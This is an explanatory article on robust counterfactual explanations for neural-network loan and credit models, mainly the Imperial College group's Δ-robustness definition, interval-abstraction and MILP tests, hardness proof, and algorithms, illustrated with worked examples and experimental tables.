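# Robust counterfactual explanations: the work of Imperial College London's Centre for Explainable AI

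## Why can a counterfactual explanation stop working when the model changes?

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, describes a change to a machine learning model's input that would have changed its output. Counterfactuals are usually used to explain automated decisions about people. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant learns what the refusal depended on and what to aim for next time, but nothing about the inside of the model.

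Suppose the applicant takes the advice. Raising an income by half takes time, and meanwhile the bank retrains its model on newer data. When the applicant reapplies with an income of £45,000, the bank scores the application with the new model and refuses again. The original statement was true of the old model, which the bank no longer uses. Wachter and colleagues were aware of the limitation and described this use of counterfactuals as advice "based on the current decision-making model".

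Since 2022, Junqi Jiang, Francesco Leofante, Antonio Rago and Francesca Toni have worked on counterfactuals that come with a proof that they survive a defined range of model changes. Their papers from 2022 to 2024 list all four in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London. Imperial's notice for the talk *Robustness Issues in Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning Models* introduces Leofante as an Imperial College Research Fellow affiliated with the university's Centre for Explainable Artificial Intelligence. Leofante's *ConTrust* describes the project he leads on the subject as a four-year effort, begun in August 2022, to extend verification techniques for neural networks to explanations. Imperial funds it through his fellowship. According to the acknowledgements in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues,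 2022), J.P. Morgan and the Royal Academy of Engineering part-funded Jiang, Rago and Toni, and the European Research Council part-funded Rago and Toni. As a bank, J.P. Morgan has an interest in how long such explanations hold, but the authors state that the views are theirs alone.

### What makes a counterfactual good

Write x for the refused application, M for the model and d for a measure of the distance between two inputs. A counterfactual x′ is then the solution of an optimisation problem:

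minimise d(x, x′) subject to M(x′) = the wanted class.

The constraint is *validity*, which means that the model gives x′ the wanted class. The quantity to minimise is *proximity*, which stands in for the effort the person must make. Most authors measure it by ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the features. Wachter and colleagues chose this measure because it tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the advice easier to state and follow. They also divided each change by the typical spread of that feature in the data, so that a £1,000 change in income does not count as 1,000 times a one-year change in age.

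A search that considers only validity and proximity can return nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals to a model of law students' grades that coded race as 0 or 1, and got race values of 0.3 and −0.4. Researchers therefore use a third measure, *plausibility*, which is how closely a counterfactual resembles real data. In *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023) restrict the search to a plausible region, which can also encode real-world constraints, such as a doctorate taking at least four years.

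The usual score for plausibility is the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the data lie around a point with how densely they lie around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means the two densities are similar, and a value well above 1 marks an outlier. Some papers report this raw value. Others, including the 2022 Imperial paper, convert it to +1 for an inlier and −1 for an outlier and then average the results, so higher is better. These averages are not comparable with the raw values.

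### Why the closest counterfactual is the most fragile

If the possible inputs are points on a plane, the decision boundary is a line between the points the model refuses and those it accepts. The closest counterfactual sits on this boundary, or as near to it as the search can get, because a point further inside the accepted side could be moved a little closer to the applicant and still be accepted. If retraining moves the boundary away from the applicant at that spot, even slightly, the counterfactual falls on the refused side.

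*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) includes a two-feature model that accepts an input when −x₁ + x₂ is at least zero. An applicant at (0.7, 0.5) scores −0.2 and is refused. A counterfactual explanation could advise raising the second feature to 0.7, which brings the score to exactly zero, enough for acceptance. If retraining then moves the first weight from −1 to −1.01, the score at (0.7, 0.7) drops to −0.007 and the applicant is refused despite following the advice. Raising the second feature to 0.75 instead, an increase a quarter larger, would have given a score of 0.043 under the new model, and the applicant would still have been accepted.

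Moving a counterfactual some extra distance makes it safer, but the direction matters too. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, illustrate this with drawings of three candidate counterfactuals for one refused applicant. The closest possible point fails when the boundary tilts after retraining. The nearest accepted example in the dataset stays valid after that tilt, since models fitted to similar data tend to make similar predictions where there is data. But it lies close to the boundary, and a different tilt invalidates it. An example from the dataset that lies well inside the accepted region stays valid after both tilts. When Dutta and colleagues retrained actual credit models with a single data point left out, more than a quarter of the closest counterfactuals from two standard methods failed.

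### Robust to what?

Researchers use "robust" for several properties. In their 2024 survey, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues list 35 methods and sort them by the disturbance each guards against.

Eighteen of them address model changes, in which the architecture stays the same but the parameters shift slightly, usually through retraining. The changed model must still assign the counterfactual to the same class.

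Another nine address imprecise execution, which the survey calls "noisy execution". The model stays the same, but the person doesn't follow the advice exactly. Someone advised to earn £5,342.04 more is unlikely to earn exactly that amount. *Robust Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides (Leofante, 2023), gives the example of an applicant who is advised to ask for £10,000 instead of £15,000, asks for £9,900 and is refused.

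Five methods aim for robustness to input changes, which requires that similar applicants receive similar advice. This is closer to fairness than to reliability. The survey cites work by Dylan Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can train a network so that people outside a protected group always get advice that requires smaller changes than the advice given to people in it.

The last three methods deal with disagreement between models. A bank can often train several models of about equal accuracy for the same task, and a counterfactual explanation that works for one may fail for another.

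A method that has one of these properties may not have the others. The survey reports that, even for linear models, robustness to model changes and robustness to imprecise execution are in general independent. The Imperial proofs cover only model changes, so they offer no guarantee to an applicant who falls £100 short of a proven counterfactual.

No counterfactual can survive every model change. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any tree ensemble (a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees) there is another that invalidates all of its counterfactuals in a given dataset. They also doubt that counterfactuals should survive every change. If the economy changes and the bank changes its lending rules in response, the old advice should no longer apply. It is more sensible to require that counterfactuals survive *small* changes, but "small" then needs a definition. *Towards Robust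 and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) limits how far the model's parameters may move, and the Imperial group adopted this approach. Dutta and colleagues reject that definition for tree ensembles because their parameters can change a great deal while their decisions hardly change. The definition may also be unsuitable for neural networks that a bank retrains from scratch, for a similar reason.

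### The lender's dilemma

Retraining also leaves the bank with an awkward choice. According to Leofante's slides, it can trust the old counterfactual, "although possibly contradicted by new data", or trash it, "possibly upsetting end users". If the new data show that people with the applicant's improved profile default more often than the bank used to think, honouring the advice means making a loan that the bank now expects to go bad. Withdrawing the advice means the applicant has spent months working towards a target the bank itself set. We can only guess how much trust the bank would lose, since none of the studies in the 2024 survey tested this on people.

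In the 2024 journal article, Jiang and colleagues also suggest that a mortgage provider could be liable for its conflicting statements, and the 2023 paper mentions financial and reputational damage. The claim about liability is conjecture. Wachter and colleagues found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not directly address explanations as a guide to future behaviour, so any liability would have to come from a contract or another law.

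Lenders could be required to honour their advice even if the model changes. Upadhyay and colleagues call it "absolutely critical" that a bank be able to do this, and Wachter and colleagues had already suggested two ways. The bank could judge an applicant's second application with the same model as the first, or it could promise by contract to grant the loan if the applicant met the terms within a set period. The Imperial researchers mention such a policy in their 2022 paper but set it aside in one sentence because it "may have unfavourable consequences for the bank". They do not specify the consequences, but presumably they mean that the bank could be forced to make bad loans.

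Dutta and colleagues give two further reasons against keeping a record of all past advice. It takes storage, and it leads to unequal treatment, because the bank would accept an applicant who has an old counterfactual and refuse a nearly identical applicant who doesn't. The storage objection looks weak, since each refusal adds only one entry, which is small compared with the application file. The objection about unequal treatment is stronger, although many people would think it relevant that one of the applicants acted on the bank's advice.

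A bank could still promise to honour its advice for a limited time, but it would have to keep that promise even when the new model disagrees with the old advice. Counterfactuals that survive retraining would make such disagreements rarer, so the technical remedy would make the contractual one easier for the bank to honour.

### Earlier methods, and the complaint against them

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by gradient search. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce an error; they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, so as to reduce

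λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate and y′ is the score they want. They raise λ until the score comes close enough to its target, and they start from several random points because a single search can get stuck. Nothing in the formula refers to any model but the present one.

The nearest-neighbour method replaces this kind of search with a look through the dataset for the closest example that the model puts in the wanted class. This example is realistic because it is a real case, but it usually lies further from the applicant and may still be near the boundary.

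ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse), by Upadhyay and colleagues, was the first method designed to account for retraining. It alternates between finding the parameter change, within the chosen limit, that most increases the current counterfactual's loss and moving the counterfactual to reduce its loss under that change. For a neural network, ROAR does this on a linear approximation of the model, so the change it finds may not be the worst one for the network itself.

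RobX, by Dutta and colleagues, is for tree ensembles. A tree ensemble's score can jump between neighbouring points, so a high score at the counterfactual itself is weak evidence that it will stay valid when the model changes. RobX takes a counterfactual from any existing method, draws 1,000 random points around it, and subtracts the standard deviation of the model's scores at those points from their mean. If the result is below a threshold τ, RobX moves the counterfactual step by step towards examples in the dataset that pass this test, until it passes too. Faisal Hamman and colleagues later adapted the test to neural networks, and the Imperial group's 2024 benchmark includes a method of that type, ST-CE, rather than RobX.

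In their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues call both ROAR and RobX heuristic because the evidence for each comes from retraining a small number of models and counting the counterfactuals that stayed valid. Even if every counterfactual stays valid on ten retrained models, some could still fail on an eleventh.

The label is slightly unfair to RobX, because Dutta and colleagues do prove a bound. If an example in the dataset passes their test with τ above 0.5, the probability that a retrained model rejects it is at most V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²), where V caps the standard deviation of the retrained models' scores at such examples. With V at 0.1 and τ at 0.7, the bound is 20%. The Imperial group also credits the method with a probabilistic guarantee in its own survey. But the bound does not cover the in-between points at which RobX stops, and it assumes that the retrained models' average score at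 the example will exceed the example's test result, which a lender cannot check before retraining.

The Imperial researchers wanted a guarantee for every model within the limit, without assuming which of them retraining will produce. They called this property Δ-robustness. Testing cannot establish it because weights are real numbers, so even a very tight limit allows infinitely many models.

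## How can one prove that a counterfactual survives every small change to a network?

A neural network passes its input through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values it receives by weights, then adds up the results and a constant called a bias. In the hidden layers, between the input and the output, each node also replaces a negative total with zero, using the ReLU function, max(0, z). If retraining changes each weight and bias only a little, one can calculate how far the output can move, and this single calculation covers infinitely many networks.

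### The set of small changes

In their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues start from a distance between two networks with the same architecture. List the weights and biases of the old network as θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and those of the new network, in the same order, as θ′₁, θ′₂ and so on. The *p-distance* between the networks is

(Σᵢ |θᵢ − θ′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, this is straight-line distance. The experiments use p = ∞, where the distance is the largest change to any single parameter.

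A *model shift* is any change to the parameters that leaves the architecture unchanged. For a chosen limit δ, the set Δ contains every model shift S for which the distance between M and S(M) is at most δ. The counterfactual has to survive every shift in Δ, including one that moves every weight by δ in the most harmful direction, even if no training run would ever produce it.

### One network with ranges for weights

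No single parameter can move by more than δ, whatever the value of p, because that change alone would exceed the limit. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace each weight w with the range [w − δ, w + δ], and do the same for each bias. The resulting network, called the *interval abstraction*, produces a range for each output instead of a single number.

In a network with one output per class, the abstraction assigns class c if the lowest possible value of output c is above the highest possible value of every other output. If no class meets this condition, it assigns none. Networks for yes-or-no decisions more often have a single output, and a score of at least zero means acceptance. The abstraction then accepts an input only if the output's whole range is at or above zero.

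A counterfactual is *Δ-robust* if the interval abstraction assigns it the desired class. Every network that Δ allows has weights within the abstraction's weight ranges, so its outputs fall within the output ranges and it also assigns the counterfactual that class.

For a linear model, the check takes one line of arithmetic. The earlier model accepts an applicant when −x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, and the advice to reach (0.7, 0.75) survived one particular retraining. If each weight can move by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score for positive inputs is −1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. At (0.7, 0.75) that score is −0.095, so the applicant would be refused. With the first feature still at 0.7, the second has to reach about 0.86 for the applicant to be accepted under every such shift.

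### A worked network

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden nodes and two outputs:

h₀ = max(0, x₀ − x₁) and h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₀)

y₀ = 1·h₀ + 0·h₁ and y₁ = 0·h₀ + 1·h₁.

The original input is (1, 2), which gives y₀ = 0 and y₁ = 1, so the network puts it in class 1. The person wants class 0. The input (2.1, 2) achieves that, with y₀ = 0.1 and y₁ = 0.

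If δ is 0.1, p = ∞ and the biases stay at zero for simplicity, each weight of 1 becomes [0.9, 1.1], each −1 becomes [−1.1, −0.9], and each 0 becomes [−0.1, 0.1]. For the input (2.1, 2), the total at the first hidden node ranges from 0.9 × 2.1 − 1.1 × 2 = −0.31 to 1.1 × 2.1 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.51. ReLU cuts off the negative part, leaving [0, 0.51]. The same calculation gives [0, 0.31] for the second hidden node. The first output then ranges from 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.31 = −0.031 to 1.1 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.592.

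| | Original (1, 2) | Counterfactual (2.1, 2) | Counterfactual (2.6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | [0, 0] | [0, 0.51] | [0.14, 1.06] |
| h₁ | [0.7, 1.3] | [0, 0.31] | [0, 0] |
| y₀ | [−0.13, 0.13] | [−0.031, 0.592] | [0.126, 1.166] |
| y₁ | [0.63, 1.43] | [−0.051, 0.392] | [−0.106, 0.106] |
| Class from the abstraction | 1 | none | 0 |

For (2.1, 2) the two output ranges overlap, so there is no proof that the counterfactual survives every small change, and in this case one such change does make it fail. If the weights into h₀ become 0.9 and −1.1 and those into h₁ become −0.9 and 1.1, then h₀ is 0 and h₁ is 0.31, and the network puts the counterfactual back in class 1.

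For (2.6, 2) the lowest value of y₀ is 0.126 and the highest value of y₁ is 0.106. The ranges do not overlap, so this counterfactual is Δ-robust. It lies 1.6 from the original input, compared with 1.1 for the fragile one.

### Must the original decision also hold?

The 2022 definition also requires *soundness*. Δ is sound for an applicant if the interval abstraction still gives the original input its original class. In the example it does, since the lowest value of y₁ at (1, 2) is 0.63 and the highest value of y₀ is 0.13. Without this condition, some model in Δ might accept the original application, and under that model there would be no rejection for the advice to explain.

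In their 2024 article, Jiang and colleagues made soundness optional. A counterfactual is Δ-robust if the abstraction gives it the desired class, and *strictly* Δ-robust if Δ is also sound. They point out that many applications, including those in earlier work on robust counterfactuals, do not need soundness. They had already dropped the requirement in an appendix to the 2022 paper, where they used the test to filter 100 counterfactuals for five refused loan applicants.

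The looser definition suits an applicant who wants a loan, because someone who follows the advice gets the loan either way. The strict definition can also rule out any guaranteed advice for applicants who only just missed acceptance, even though they need to change least, because they are the most likely to be accepted by some slightly shifted model. Strictness matters more to someone who reads the counterfactual as an explanation of what made the difference between rejection and acceptance.

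### Borrowing from network verification

The Imperial group holds the input fixed at the counterfactual and lets the network's weights vary. Researchers who verify neural networks usually do the opposite, fixing the weights and varying the input. They might try to prove, for example, that no sensor reading within a certain region leads an aircraft's collision-avoidance network to give a dangerous instruction.

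The group took networks with ranges for weights from *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020), which uses them to shrink large networks. It merges nodes and gives each merged connection a range to represent the different weights of the original connections. Suppose two nodes merge into one, the two nodes they feed also merge, and the four connections between them have weights 7, 8, 10 and 11. The new connection gets the range [14, 22], double the original range of [7, 11], because one input now replaces two. For a collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 nodes, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's solver returned no answer until they merged nodes. Jiang and colleagues use the ranges to represent how retraining might change the weights, and they don't merge any nodes.

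They also adapted the earlier method for calculating the output range, which uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). A MILP solver finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity subject to linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. For a hidden node j that receives values vₗ from the layer before, the constraints are:

- vⱼ ≥ 0
- vⱼ ≤ C(1 − ξⱼ)
- vⱼ ≥ Σₗ (wⱼₗ − δ)vₗ + (bⱼ − δ)
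- vⱼ ≤ Σₗ (wⱼₗ + δ)vₗ + (bⱼ + δ) + Cξⱼ

Here C is a constant larger than any value a node can take, and ξⱼ is a variable equal to 0 or 1. If ξⱼ is 1, the node is off, because the second constraint forces its value to zero and C is large enough that the fourth has no effect. If ξⱼ is 0, the node is on, and its value can lie anywhere between the two sums. The output node's value is bounded only by the two sums, without ξ or the ban on negative values.

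To test a counterfactual x′ for a network with a single output, one fixes the input at x′ and uses the solver to find the smallest possible output. If that minimum is at least zero, the counterfactual is Δ-robust.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal use the two ends of each weight's range in the constraints, rather than variables for the shifted weights. Such variables would multiply the node values, which are also unknown, making the problem nonlinear. When a node's value is not negative, the smallest weight gives the smallest product and the largest weight gives the largest.

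ReLU keeps values in the hidden layers non-negative, but inputs can be negative. For example, if an input is −1 and its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between −1.1 and −0.9, but the constraints as printed would require it to be at least −0.9 and at most −1.1. The published experiments use features scaled to run from 0 to 1 in the data, where the problem does not arise. Anyone who centres features on zero, another common practice, must swap the two ends of the range for negative inputs.

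### When the test is exact

A failed test can mean that some network in Δ rejects the counterfactual, or only that the method is too coarse to rule this out. For a network with a single output and p = ∞, it always means that some network in Δ rejects the counterfactual. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that the constraints for each layer allow exactly the values that some choice of weights can produce. Each weight belongs to only one layer, so the choices for all the layers can be combined into one network. The smallest output the solver finds is therefore the output of a network in Δ.

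With other values of p, the test is sufficient but not necessary, so a counterfactual that fails it may still be safe. If all eight weights in the example network move by 0.1, the straight-line distance is about 0.28. A limit of 0.1 with p = 2 excludes the changed network, but the interval abstraction still includes it.

Having several outputs causes a similar loss, even with p = ∞, because the published test calculates a separate range for each output. For the input (2.5, 2) in the example network, the range is [0.045, 1.045] for y₀ and [−0.095, 0.095] for y₁, so the ranges overlap and the test fails. But the counterfactual is safe. Since h₁ is always zero here, both outputs are multiples of h₀, which is at least 0.05. The multiplier is at least 0.9 for y₀ and at most 0.1 for y₁, so y₀ exceeds y₁ by at least 0.04 in every shifted network. The test fails because it compares the lowest y₀,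 which occurs when h₀ is small, with the highest y₁, which occurs when h₀ is large, and these cannot occur in the same network. Minimising the difference between the wanted output and each other output would make the test exact and take one fewer optimisation problem.

Plain interval arithmetic, used in the hand calculation above, has the same weakness in deeper networks. Suppose hidden nodes y₀ and y₁ feed a single output, y₀ − y₁, whose two weights can also move by 0.1. For (2.5, 2), interval arithmetic gives a lowest possible output of 0.9 × 0.045 − 1.1 × 0.095, or about −0.064. MILP finds the true minimum, 0.035, because it keeps h₀ as one variable that both nodes share.

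Interval arithmetic is exact for a network with one hidden layer and one output. The input is fixed and each hidden node has its own weights, so all the hidden nodes can reach their extreme values at once. The networks in the 2022 experiments were of this kind, so this simpler method would have given the same results as the MILP test. The 2024 experiments used two hidden layers of 6 to 20 nodes each, where the MILP test can prove more counterfactuals robust.

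### Why the exact test is slow in general

MILP solvers can take very long on large networks, and a better exact method is unlikely to solve this problem. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that deciding whether a counterfactual is *not* robust is NP-complete. Anyone who has a network in Δ that rejects the counterfactual can confirm the failure by running the counterfactual through it. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

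The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Marzari and colleagues turn any such formula into a network, an input and a limit δ such that a shifted network can reach the decision threshold if and only if the formula has a solution.

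An earlier proof about network verification encoded the true and false values in the network's input. Here the input is fixed, so the weights encode them instead. For each variable, the construction includes a weight whose range contains 0 and δ, followed by a weight that can equal 1/δ. Setting the first weight to 0 produces 0, for false, and setting it to δ produces 1, for true. The first weight could also take a value in between, so another group of nodes checks that the result is exactly 0 or 1.

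Further nodes act as "not", "or" and "and" gates. Their weights can also shift, so Marzari and colleagues keep δ below 2/25 to prevent a false clause from being counted as true. With n variables and m clauses, the final node adds the n checks and the m clause results, subtracts n + m and adds one half. It reaches 0.5 only if every check and every clause equals 1. A solver that could quickly decide whether any shifted network reaches 0.5 could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

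The result concerns the worst case, and small networks can still be manageable. Depth is part of the difficulty, since interval arithmetic can settle the question in a single pass when a network has one hidden layer and one output. For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues propose testing a random sample of shifts, which is faster but gives up certainty.

### Several models at once

Δ contains only the neighbours of one network, so Δ-robustness does not help a bank whose advice has to work for several quite different models. For *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity* (2023), Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani trained networks on German credit data, varying only the random starting point. They generated counterfactuals for one network with a common gradient-based method and tested them on the others. Half were valid when there were two networks, and about a fifth when there were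 five.

They combine the models into a *product network*, which runs them side by side on the same input and adds layers that check whether all of them give the desired class. Existing verification tools can then analyse the models as a single network. Deciding whether a suitable counterfactual exists within a given distance is again NP-complete, but their MILP version found one for 50 small networks in about 12 seconds.

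The models need not be close to one another, and the theory also covers models with different architectures. But the bank must already have every model on the list, so the guarantee does not extend to next year's retrained model. The advice can also require larger changes. On an air-pollution dataset, the average distance was 0.57 for five networks, compared with 0.20 for a standard method on one network. Leofante and colleagues describe the increase across their datasets as slight, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

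A counterfactual that satisfies every model may not exist, and the models may disagree about the original application. The four Imperial authors address both problems with computational argumentation, a set of methods for determining which claims can be accepted together when some conflict. Jiang, Rago and colleagues introduced the approach in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)* (2023) and extended it in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025).

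The method starts with one counterfactual per model and treats both models and counterfactuals as arguments. Two models attack each other if they disagree about the applicant. A model and a counterfactual attack each other if the counterfactual is invalid for that model. Each model and its own counterfactual support each other. If the bank ranks the models, for instance by accuracy, a lower-ranked model cannot attack a higher-ranked one. The method looks for the largest set of arguments that has no internal conflict and can counter every attack from outside. In the main version, every counterfactual in the chosen set is valid for every model in the set.

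This requirement is weaker than validity for all the models, and meeting it can change the decision. In one example, three of five models reject an application, but the counterfactual from each of the three fails on one of the other two. A majority vote would reject the application and leave the applicant with no counterfactual that works on all three models. When the models are ranked by accuracy and then by simplicity, the argumentation method selects the other two models, whose counterfactuals are compatible, and accepts the application.

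## How are counterfactuals with a guarantee found, and what do they cost?

Standard methods hardly ever produce a Δ-robust counterfactual by chance. In their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues tested four methods on four datasets: credit applications, loans backed by the US Small Business Administration (SBA), diabetes diagnoses and nitrogen dioxide pollution. For each dataset, they trained a small network on one part and kept the rest as new data. To see how far the parameters move in practice, they continued training on growing portions of the new data and recorded the largest change to any parameter. They capped δ at the largest value for which Δ was sound for at least 50 test inputs. The cap was 0.11 for the diabetes and SBA data, 0.05 for credit and 0.02 for pollution.

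Three of the methods do not account for retraining: the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues; Proto, a gradient search that also pulls the counterfactual towards typical examples of the wanted class; and MILP, which finds the closest counterfactual exactly. Jiang and colleagues took 50 counterfactuals per dataset from each of these and from the fourth method, ROAR, and measured *Δ-validity*, the share that are Δ-robust. For the first three methods, Δ-validity fell to zero by the time δ reached 10% of its cap. ROAR did better, but its Δ-validity also declined as δ grew.

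The MILP method's Δ-validity of zero follows almost directly from the definition. The closest counterfactual scores exactly at the threshold, and Δ includes shifts that lower the output node's bias, so even a tiny δ is enough to produce a refusal. A counterfactual that fails under one of these shifts can still survive retraining. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the credit model, 74% of the MILP method's counterfactuals stayed valid.

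### The price of a guarantee with two features

The two-feature model from Jiang and colleagues' 2024 article illustrates the downside of a guarantee. The model accepts an input when −x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, and it has no bias term. The applicant is again at (0.7, 0.5), and δ is 0.1.

In a linear model with weights w, the most harmful shift lowers the weight of every positive feature by δ and raises the weight of every negative one by δ. Either way, feature i contributes δ|x′ᵢ| less to the score. A counterfactual x′ is therefore Δ-robust exactly when

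w·x′ − δ‖x′‖₁ ≥ 0,

where ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The second term is the safety margin, which grows with δ and with the size of the inputs.

An applicant who changes only x₂ would have to raise it to about 0.856 instead of 0.7, so the required change grows from 0.2 to about 0.356, or by 78%. If the model also had a bias that could move by 0.1, x₂ would have to reach 0.967. With no bias but a δ of 0.2, it would have to reach 1.05, which is impossible if the feature runs from 0 to 1.

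The guarantee can also change which advice is best. Without it, lowering x₁ by 0.2 works as well as raising x₂ by 0.2. Under the most harmful shift, the weights are −1.1 and 0.9, so changing x₁ has more effect, and lowering it by only 0.291, to 0.409, is enough. An algorithm that extends an ordinary counterfactual in the same direction can miss this smaller change.

### Pushing an existing method until it passes

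The algorithm in the 2022 paper builds on an existing method, called the base method. It first builds the interval abstraction and checks that Δ is sound for the applicant. It then runs the base method and applies the MILP test to the resulting counterfactual. If the counterfactual passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, it adjusts the base method's settings to allow a more distant counterfactual and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

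The adjustment depends on the base method. For the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, the loop raises the target probability in steps of 0.1 and tries four different weights on distance at each step. For Proto, it raises the margin by which the wanted class must beat the other. For the MILP method, it raises the minimum score by 0.2 at a time, up to 20. The adjusted versions, marked -R, took an average of 25, 6 and 35 rounds respectively.

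Any counterfactual that passes the test comes with a proof, but the loop can run out of rounds even when a robust counterfactual exists. The 2022 version then reports failure. The 2024 version returns the last counterfactual it tried, which has no proof, so a bank would need to check the test result before promising anything.

The loop can also return a robust counterfactual that isn't the closest one. In the two-feature example, MILP-R would start with a minimum score of 0 and fail. It would then require 0.2, which takes a total change of 0.4 and passes, although a total change of 0.291 would have been enough. Smaller steps would only partly fix this, because the loop raises the score under the current model, where the two features are interchangeable.

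Jiang and colleagues retrained each network on the combined old and new data to test whether the extra distance helps in practice. The table shows how adding the loop changed each base method's results. Plausibility here is the average score when each inlier counts as +1 and each outlier as −1.

| Dataset | Base method | Retraining validity | Distance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Wachter | 0% → 100% | 0.051 → 0.122 | 0.96 → 1.00 |
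| Diabetes | Proto | 18% → 96% | 0.063 → 0.104 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Diabetes | MILP | 0% → 100% | 0.049 → 0.212 | 0.96 → −0.48 |
| Pollution | Wachter | 32% → 100% | 0.035 → 0.084 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Pollution | Proto | 32% → 100% | 0.036 → 0.069 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Pollution | MILP | 32% → 100% | 0.032 → 0.059 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| SBA | Wachter | 92% → 92% | 0.018 → 0.023 | −0.57 → −0.78 |
| SBA | Proto | 6% → 88% | 0.008 → 0.011 | 0.60 → −0.02 |
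| SBA | MILP | 4% → 100% | 0.007 → 0.018 | 0.56 → −0.88 |
| Credit | Proto | 22% → 30% | 0.313 → 0.300 | −1.00 → −1.00 |
| Credit | MILP | 74% → 100% | 0.024 → 0.031 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The paper's text gives the improvement as 68–100%. If these are percentage points, the range fits eight of the eleven rows. The exceptions are the MILP method, which gained 26 points on the credit data, Proto, which gained 8 on the same data, and the Wachter method, which gained nothing on the SBA data, where 92% of its counterfactuals already survived. Only 24% of Proto's counterfactuals for the credit data worked on the original model, before any retraining, and the loop can do little for a base method that rarely finds valid counterfactuals.

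The trade-off was worst on the diabetes data, where MILP-R raised retraining validity from 0% to 100% but more than quadrupled the average distance. Based on the plausibility scores, 98% of the MILP method's counterfactuals were inliers before the loop and only 26% after it. The Wachter method also reached 100% validity, with little more than half the distance and no outliers. That comparison somewhat favours the Wachter method, because MILP-R was the only version whose counterfactuals always passed the Δ-robustness test. Still, nothing in MILP-R keeps its counterfactuals near real data. It looks for the closest point with a high score, which can have a combination of features that no real patient has.

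ROAR scored 14% on the diabetes data and 34% on the pollution data, well below the adjusted methods. But Jiang and colleagues ran ROAR with its default settings, while the loop in effect tuned the competing methods for robustness. The evidence for the loop is also thin because it comes from a single retrained network per dataset. Each of these networks had moved further from the original than δ allows, so no proof covered it. The table shows that a safety margin usually helps, which is weaker than the guarantee proved for shifts within δ.

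### Searching the training data

In their 2024 article, Jiang and colleagues add RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations), an algorithm that needs no base method. It combines the nearest-neighbour method with the Δ-robustness test. RNCE stores the training examples from the wanted class in a k-d tree, an index for quickly finding the nearest example to a given point. It then tests these examples in order of distance from the applicant and picks the first that passes.

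A bank can instead test the whole dataset in advance and store only the robust examples. This takes longer at the start, but later searches need no further tests, and their running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. Testing in advance makes sense for a bank with many refused applicants, but testing examples as they come up is usually faster if there are only a handful.

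The nearest robust example may still be far from the applicant, so RNCE has an optional line search. It tries points on the straight line from the example to the applicant, lowering the weight on the example by 0.05 each time, and keeps a closer point only if it also passes the test. Suppose the nearest robust example in the two-feature case is (0.4, 0.8), at a distance of 0.6. The worst-case score along the line reaches zero at a distance of 0.32, so the search could reduce the distance by almost half at most. It could not find the solution at a distance of 0.291, because that point isn't on the line.

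RNCE returns only counterfactuals that pass the test, and it always returns one if the training data contain at least one Δ-robust example in the wanted class. Jiang and colleagues call the algorithm complete under this condition. If δ is large, the training data may contain no such example, even when a robust counterfactual exists outside the data. A bank can check the condition before it refuses anyone, but it cannot know in advance whether the 2022 loop will succeed.

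Using real examples creates a privacy problem. Without the line search, RNCE's advice to a refused applicant is an exact copy of someone else's record. If the record has many features, the applicant might be able to work out whose it is.

### Alternating between advice and the worst model

PROPLACE, from the group's 2023 paper, looks for the closest robust counterfactual within a plausible region. To build the region, Jiang and colleagues find the applicant's k nearest Δ-robust examples in the training data, then take the *convex hull* of these examples and the applicant, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Without the applicant, the region would exclude closer counterfactuals, because the robust examples tend to lie deep inside the accepted side.

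Within this region, PROPLACE keeps a list of models, which at first contains only the current one, and repeats two steps:

1. Find the closest point in the region that every model on the list accepts.
2. Find the model in Δ that gives this point the lowest score. If even that model accepts the point, stop and return it. Otherwise add the model to the list and go back to step 1.

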